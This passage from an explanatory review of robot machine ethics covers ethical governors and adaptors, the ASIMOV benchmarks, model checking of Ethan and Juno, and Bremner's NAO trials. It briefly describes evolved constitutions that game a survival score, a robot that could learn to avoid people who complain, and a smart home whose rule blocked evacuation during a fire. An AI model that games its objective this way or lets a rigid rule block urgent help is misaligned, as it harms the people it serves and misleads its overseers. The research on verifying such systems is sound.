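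A later version of the benchmark shows why such a check may fail even when the rule is clear. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a physical limit, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The three leading models did much better at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario, averaging 92.3%, so identifying a danger in text is evidently easier for models than judging from a picture which objects are too heavy.

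Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which matters because a robot may have to run its governor on board. Further training on examples of reasoning about physical limits helped, and Jindal and colleagues report that their trained models outperformed all the leading models. These figures are from September 2025, and newer models may well do better. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for how embodied AI understands and responds to risk, cites both ASIMOV papers.

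### Which of these designs can change their norms?

| Design | What it restricts | Signal for adaptation | What changes | Can the norms change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical conscience | Any action, by adjusting it | Size of norm violations | The action; guilt is for overseers | Only if people change them |
| Noe | Nothing outright | Emotions of the agent and bystanders | How attractive a violation looks | No |
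| MultiA | Nothing outright | Sympathy with other agents | Learned behaviour | It relies on sympathy instead |
| Neuro-symbolic governor | Whole tasks | None after training | Nothing after training | Only through retraining |
| Normative supervisor | A learning agent's actions | The agent's task reward | Learned behaviour | Only if people rewrite them |
| GRACE | Types of action | An adviser's corrections | Rules and their ranking | Yes |
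| Robot constitution | Instructions to the robot | Imagined failures of a rule | Wording of the rules | Yes, before use |

Only GRACE revises its norms because of something the system did, and it depends on an adviser to notice the problem. Arkin's adaptor detects unexpected damage itself but cannot identify which norm was missing. The two would work well together. When harm exceeded the prediction, the adaptor could withdraw the risky option at once and send the case to the adviser, who would decide whether the rules needed to change. Nobody appears to have built this combination.

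Letting software choose new norms by their results is riskier. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes an automated search for constitutions that keep a society of simulated agents stable. In one of its worlds, an overseer eliminates the lowest contributor every ten turns. The best constitution's first rule is to deposit resources immediately, and its second is to stay well ahead of the lowest contributor on the team. These rules may raise the score, but they are more like advice on surviving than ethical norms. A robot whose norms evolved to reduce complaints could similarly learn to avoid the people who complain.

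A governor can also restrict how a robot changes itself, as a safeguard alongside limits on its actions. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes that a robot test each update to itself before adopting it. The update must be small, pass a check in simulation, leave protected safety skills no worse, and match what the operator intends. The simulation must accurately model the robot's body as it wears. If a humanoid's grip has weakened but the model has not been updated, a faster way of carrying hot soup could pass the check even though the real hand cannot manage it.

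## How can such a robot be tested and verified?

A governed robot can fail in three ways. Its program might not follow its norms, the norms might be unacceptable, or the robot might cause as much harm as it would have caused without them. For example, the care-home robot may not hand over a second painkiller within six hours. A programmer can check that it never hands one over when its records show a dose in the last six hours. Doctors and residents have to judge whether six hours is the right limit. Finding out whether the governor reduces overdoses or only leaves more pain untreated would require comparing care with and without it.

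No single method covers all of this:

| Method | Does the program follow its norms? | Are the norms acceptable? | Does the robot cause less harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario demonstration (Arkin's cemetery and convoy) | In the cases shown | No answer | No answer |
| Parameter sweep (the weights at the radiation site) | No answer | Shows what each setting leads to | Only in the simulation |
| Robot trial (the e-pucks and the hole) | In the trials run | No answer | Yes, if there is an ungoverned comparison |
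| User study (the videos of the Parkinson's mediator) | No answer | For the people asked | No answer |
| Benchmark (ASIMOV) | No answer | Compares verdicts with people's judgements | No answer |
| Model checking | In every case the model contains | Only where people agree on the right action | No answer |

### How does model checking work?

Model checking automatically checks whether every possible run of a system model has a stated property. Dennis illustrates it with a robot that has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The checker runs the program on all four combinations of these beliefs and confirms that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The result does not depend on whether the obstacle is real or the brakes work.

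In 2015, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to the consequence engine that the e-pucks had used to keep "people" out of a hole. They replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares, because a real robot can be in an unlimited number of positions. They also rebuilt the engine in a small language designed for checking, so their proofs do not cover the Python code that ran on the e-pucks.

The hole is in the middle of the grid, and the robot and two people start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, while each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine keeps the actions least bad for the people and, from those, the ones least bad for the robot. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

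The checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not confirm that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person who needs help. Dennis and colleagues therefore added two facts for the robot to perceive: that a person is in danger, and that there is a safe path to that person. They could then prove something more limited. If the robot believes that person 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never believe that she has fallen in. One can write this as

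□((B(danger) ∧ B(path)) → □¬B(fallen))

where □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes".

The published formula closes the first bracket before the arrow. Under the usual conventions, it would then apply only to runs in which person 1 is in danger at every step. Nobody starts in danger, so there are no such runs, and the formula would be true of any robot. Dennis and colleagues presumably meant the version above, but a small slip like this can let a proof succeed without showing anything about how the robot behaves.

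Even the corrected property depends heavily on the robot's perception. The simulated robot received information about every danger and every safe path. A real robot that never detected danger would satisfy the property even if people fell into the hole, because the "if" part would never be true.

They proved the same property for person 2, although one might expect it to fail when both people are in danger and the robot can reach only one. It held because, whenever both people moved towards the hole together, the hole happened to block the robot's way to person 2, so there was no safe path.

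To find out how often this mattered, Dennis and colleagues exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. Person 1 never fell in, but person 2 did with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the same far corner because that was the safe square nearest its goal. Choosing at random among equally good squares would have changed the result. So a detail of the navigation code that nobody had written as an ethical norm determined who was saved. The figure is a poor guide to the behavior of real robots, which cannot cross the arena in one step.

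Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine on its own, without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. Each action had 16 possible combinations, giving 65,536 for all four actions. In every case, if the engine selected an action that put the human in the hole, every other action did too. If it selected an action that put the robot in the hole, every alternative either did the same or harmed the human. This is good evidence that the rebuilt engine follows its order of priorities, whatever the simulator predicts.

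### What if every option is bad?

A governor that can only veto actions is of little use to a vehicle that cannot safely do nothing. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe Ethan, the BDI language used to program the unmanned aircraft that turns left rather than risk hitting people. They assume the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical, so it uses its ranking of ethical concerns only when it has no plan or the one it has tried isn't working. An external planner then proposes new plans and lists the concerns each might violate.

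In that example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A pure veto would have blocked all three plans, and the aircraft would have rolled on towards the manned aircraft ahead. These are the plans, with two sets of ranks from the article. A higher rank is supposed to mean a more serious violation.

| Plan | What it puts at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the program listing |
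|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, a person | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue | A manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The listing reverses the ranks, so continuing would count as the least unethical plan. This is probably a misprint, because the article reports that the aircraft turned left, and its other listing has the ranks the right way round. But a proof that the aircraft always selects the plan ranked least unethical would succeed with either set of ranks, so it doesn't show that the ranking is right.

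Dennis describes three ways in which her group explored Ethan's choices:

- They used unnamed plans with every combination of violated concerns, and checked that the aircraft always selected the least unethical.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.
- They varied whether each plan succeeded, and checked that the aircraft still made the least unethical choice.

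The check on road landings is the most useful for catching a reversed ranking, because people can recognise the outcome it tests as right or wrong. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner omitted the person beside the runway, the aircraft might turn right and the proof would still hold.

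### Can a proof cover a real robot?

Bremner and colleagues tried to bring the proof closer to the code that runs on a robot. To make the decision-making part of their ethical layer verifiable, they used software that automatically translates its Python code into a model that a checker can explore. They also wanted the layer to be proactive and transparent. Its planner suggests three points where the robot could intercept someone who is walking into danger, and an "ethical black box" keeps a timestamped record of the robot's beliefs, its options, their scores and the rules it applied.

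One experiment used Asimov's laws as a test code, which required the robot to protect humans first, then obey them, then protect itself. Two NAO humanoid robots, one playing the human, shared a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with a "dangerous" object and a safe one.

| Ethical robot's goal | The "human" | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous object, its own choice | Stands still | Went to the safe object instead |
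| Dangerous object, on the human's order | Stands still | Obeyed |
| Safe object | Walks towards danger | Intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| Dangerous object, on the human's order | Walks towards danger | Intercepted the human first, then obeyed |
| Safe object, with an extra rule that favours arriving early | Walks towards danger | Intercepted the human later and closer to the danger |

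The robot followed the laws in all five experiments, but Bremner and colleagues report only one trial of each, which they describe as representative of several. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The robots also relied on four overhead cameras and walked at no more than 4 centimetres per second, so the trials did not test perception or quick reactions.

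In the last experiment, the researchers added the rule and also reduced the danger distance, at which the robot counted itself or the human as endangered, from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. Under the old setting, both usable interception points put the robot at risk, so the law of self-protection determined its choice and the new rule would have had no effect. These distances are ethical settings as much as the laws are. Bremner and colleagues note that a large danger distance can make the robot more inclined to protect itself.

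For the proof, they supplied the decision module with every possible result of comparing its options. With two options, the model had 1,192 states, and each of the three laws took less than a minute to check. With three options, the checker was still running after a week, so they stopped it.

The reason is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of options. For each pair of options, three measures can favour either option or neither, and two more always favour one. Each pair therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 possible results. The total is then doubled because the robot may or may not believe that danger is close. Two options form one pair and give 216 combinations, while three options form three pairs and give about 2.5 million.

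Many of these combinations are impossible in reality. For example, option A might be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, which leaves the robot with no best option, so it selects nothing. The checker found such a counterexample when Bremner and colleagues tested whether the robot always selects some task. Comparisons of distances cannot be circular, so they restricted the checker to consistent comparisons. It then proved all the properties for three options, in a model with 1,708,076 states, though each of the laws took between 64 and 77 hours to check.

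The robot in the rescue experiments compared five options: the two objects and three interception points. Bremner and colleagues consider it sufficient to check three options because the planner adds three, but the published decision procedure compares these with the original two. The checker did not explore the five-option case. The result very probably extends to it, since the procedure compares options in pairs and the comparisons are consistent, but showing this would take a separate mathematical argument.

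They write that nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". They also mention a method for monitoring a robot in use and detecting when an assumption behind the proof fails. That would be valuable for any governor, because the robot could slow down or call a person once its guarantee no longer applied.

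### What can be proved when the norms depend on context?

In the systems above, the priorities are the same at all times and places. A smart home needs more flexibility, since people want light in the evening but not while they are asleep. Juno, a system that Dennis and colleagues built in 2021, starts with a default set of values and goals, called its ethical encoding. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night and people are awake", and a list of changes to make to the default while the condition is true. At every cycle, Juno returns to the default and applies the changes for all current contexts. Contexts that can occur together must not assign different values to the same thing.

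They gave Juno control of the lights, a games console and the evacuation of the house, and tried two ethical theories. The utilitarian version turns on the console to quiet noisy children whenever a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. The Kantian version turns it on only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from the presents, whereas quieting them so a parent can watch television would use them merely as a means.

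Although the two versions disagree about the console, Dennis and colleagues proved the same safety property for both:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

Here ◇ means "eventually" and D means that the house has attempted the action. The checker explored every sequence of changes in context, including a fire that starts at night while a parent is wrapping presents. One can therefore prove that certain behaviour stays the same even when the norms vary. If a resident changed the values and broke the property, the checker could show a sequence of events that leads to the failure. "Eventually" is a weak requirement, since an attempt after an hour would satisfy it, and a fire-safety engineer would want a time limit.

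### Why isn't it enough for people to approve the norms?

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that the rules need checking as well as the program, even if residents have read and approved them. They point to an earlier smart home that would not evacuate. It ran in Juno and used the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as the means to a good one.

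There was a fire in the house, and it was dark. The designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The house reasoned as follows:

1. People can leave only if they can see.
2. They can see only if the lights are on.
3. Having the lights on is a bad effect, since its value is negative.
4. The bad effect would be the means of getting people to safety, so the plan is impermissible.

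The total value of the plan was 10 − 1 = 9, but this made no difference, because the principle forbids a bad means however small the harm. Each line of the encoding looks sensible, and a resident could easily have approved all of them. Dennis and Fisher did not notice the problem when they wrote the encoding, and their group could not at first agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, which removes it from the chain that leads to safety.

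They conclude that ethical systems need two kinds of check. One confirms that the program applies its theory correctly, as the check on the smart home did. In the other, people state what should happen in particular situations and look for exceptions. The second kind is probably the better way to involve ordinary people, who can say with confidence that a burning house should be evacuated but may have no view on whether lighting should have a value of −1. However, it covers only the situations that somebody thinks of, and it doesn't help where people disagree about the right action.

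### What would have to be proved about an adaptor?

Arkin's rule that a disabled weapon w stays disabled unless operators override the adaptor is easy to state as a property:

□(disabled(w) → ○(disabled(w) ∨ override))

The adaptor acts on the guilt variable only when it crosses a threshold, so a model checker could track bands of guilt instead of exact values, which could create too many states to explore. For the rotorcraft with three kinds of weapon, four bands are enough: nothing disabled, bombs disabled, bombs and missiles disabled, and everything disabled. The checker would have to confirm that the program can move up through the bands but never down.

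Even such a simple rule would be worth checking, because a program that allowed negative guilt could return a weapon to the robot. A checker would also find the flaw in the operator's override if someone used it to try to prove that the robot never fires after an order to stop.

An adaptor in a care robot must also leave the robot at least one permitted way to fulfil any obligation that applies, because losing options can itself be dangerous. For example, no amount of accumulated harm should stop the robot from calling for help when a resident does not answer.

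An adaptor is harder to verify if its settings can move in both directions, as they could if it adjusted the weights on safety and autonomy. Juno suggests an approach for weights that can take only a few values. A designer could treat each value as a context and check every sequence of changes. On the inspection site, the designer might check that, at every permitted setting, the robot warns anyone about to enter a red cell.

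Learned behaviour is even harder to verify if nobody can read it as rules. Dennis and Fisher note that existing techniques work when a system learns explicit norms. For other learned systems, results tend to be probabilities that depend on strong assumptions, and testing may be the only practical option. A designer can avoid part of the problem by proving instead that a fixed governor blocks forbidden actions whatever the behavioural controller proposes. That proof still holds after the controller learns something new, which is perhaps the best technical reason to keep the norm layer separate from the adaptive layer. However, the proof does not fill any gaps in the norms.

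Verifying these properties would not show that the adaptor reduces harm, because it could disable the robot's weapons exactly as designed but do so too late or for the wrong reason.

### How thoroughly have researchers evaluated such systems?

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers that describe 48 ethical machines. It groups the papers by whether they evaluated their machines with tests against a benchmark, with proofs, informally (for example, with worked examples), or not at all. More than half had an informal evaluation or none, and the rest were split about evenly between tests and proofs. The survey classifies the evaluation of Arkin's 2007 design as informal. Only three of the classified papers used a model checker, including the 2015 study of the consequence engine and the 2016 study of Ethan.

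Few authors published their code, which makes it hard for others to repeat or extend the work. The survey's most recent systems date from 2018, so its figures leave out Juno and the newer designs based on language models.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also explain why tests are hard to design. A test needs a standard of correct behaviour, which might come from the public, experts or the law. Public opinion differs between cultures and has sometimes been terribly wrong, as it was about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions, and the law leaves much of everyday morality unregulated, including most lies. But Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against exaggerating the difficulty, because dilemmas are rare and people largely agree about how to behave in most situations. That is a good reason to begin with everyday cases. For example, nearly everyone would agree that a robot should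 not give a resident somebody else's medicine, so testing for that does not require a theory of ethics.

### Which experiment would separate the governor from the adaptor?

The most informative experiment would run the same robot in the same situations under four conditions:

| | Adaptor off | Adaptor on |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor off** | Harm that the behavioural controller causes by itself | Effect of reacting to harm without any norms |
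| **Governor on** | Effect of the norms | The complete design |

Let H be the average harm per mission with neither the governor nor the adaptor, H_G with only the governor, H_A with only the adaptor and H_GA with both. The governor alone prevents H − H_G, and the adaptor alone prevents H − H_A. For someone who already has a governor, the most important figure is H_G − H_GA, the additional harm that the adaptor prevents. This could be much smaller than H − H_A if the governor already blocks most of the actions that would trigger the adaptor.

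Arkin's adaptor relies on the damage estimate, so the estimator would have to keep running when the governor is off, without blocking any actions. The behavioural controller should also be reasonably competent, unlike the one in Arkin's prototype.

Researchers would need to measure at least four things:

- **Harm.** The count should come from the simulator or from independent observers, and include victims that the robot missed.
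- **Blocked permissible actions.** People who do not know which condition they are judging should decide whether each blocked action was in fact acceptable.
- **Task success.** A robot that never delivers a tablet causes no overdoses, but it also leaves people in pain.
- **Behaviour under faulty perception.** Each condition should run with accurate sensors, with occasional random errors, and with one persistent error such as an outdated map. In further runs, the robot should learn of only half the harm it causes.

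A useful fifth condition would keep the governor on and stop the robot at random, as often as the adaptor would have. This would show whether the adaptor prevents more harm than simply having the robot do less.

The experiment would need many runs. Suppose that 20% of actions are harmful with the governor alone and 12% with both parts, as in the earlier example with the bad map. A common approximation for the number of actions in each condition is

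n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. With p = 0.16 and δ = 0.08, n is about 336. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level if the actions are independent. Actions by a robot with a bad map are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

The published work falls well short of this. Arkin's group demonstrated both the governor and the adaptor but did not switch either off for comparison. The systems described by Bremner and colleagues and by Cardoso and colleagues had no adaptor.

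Several hundred runs per condition would be easy to do in a simulator like MissionLab. A later trial could use a real care robot that sorts coloured sweets instead of pills for volunteers. Giving someone the wrong sweet would count as harm, and the researchers could mislabel a few boxes to test how well each version of the robot handles the errors.
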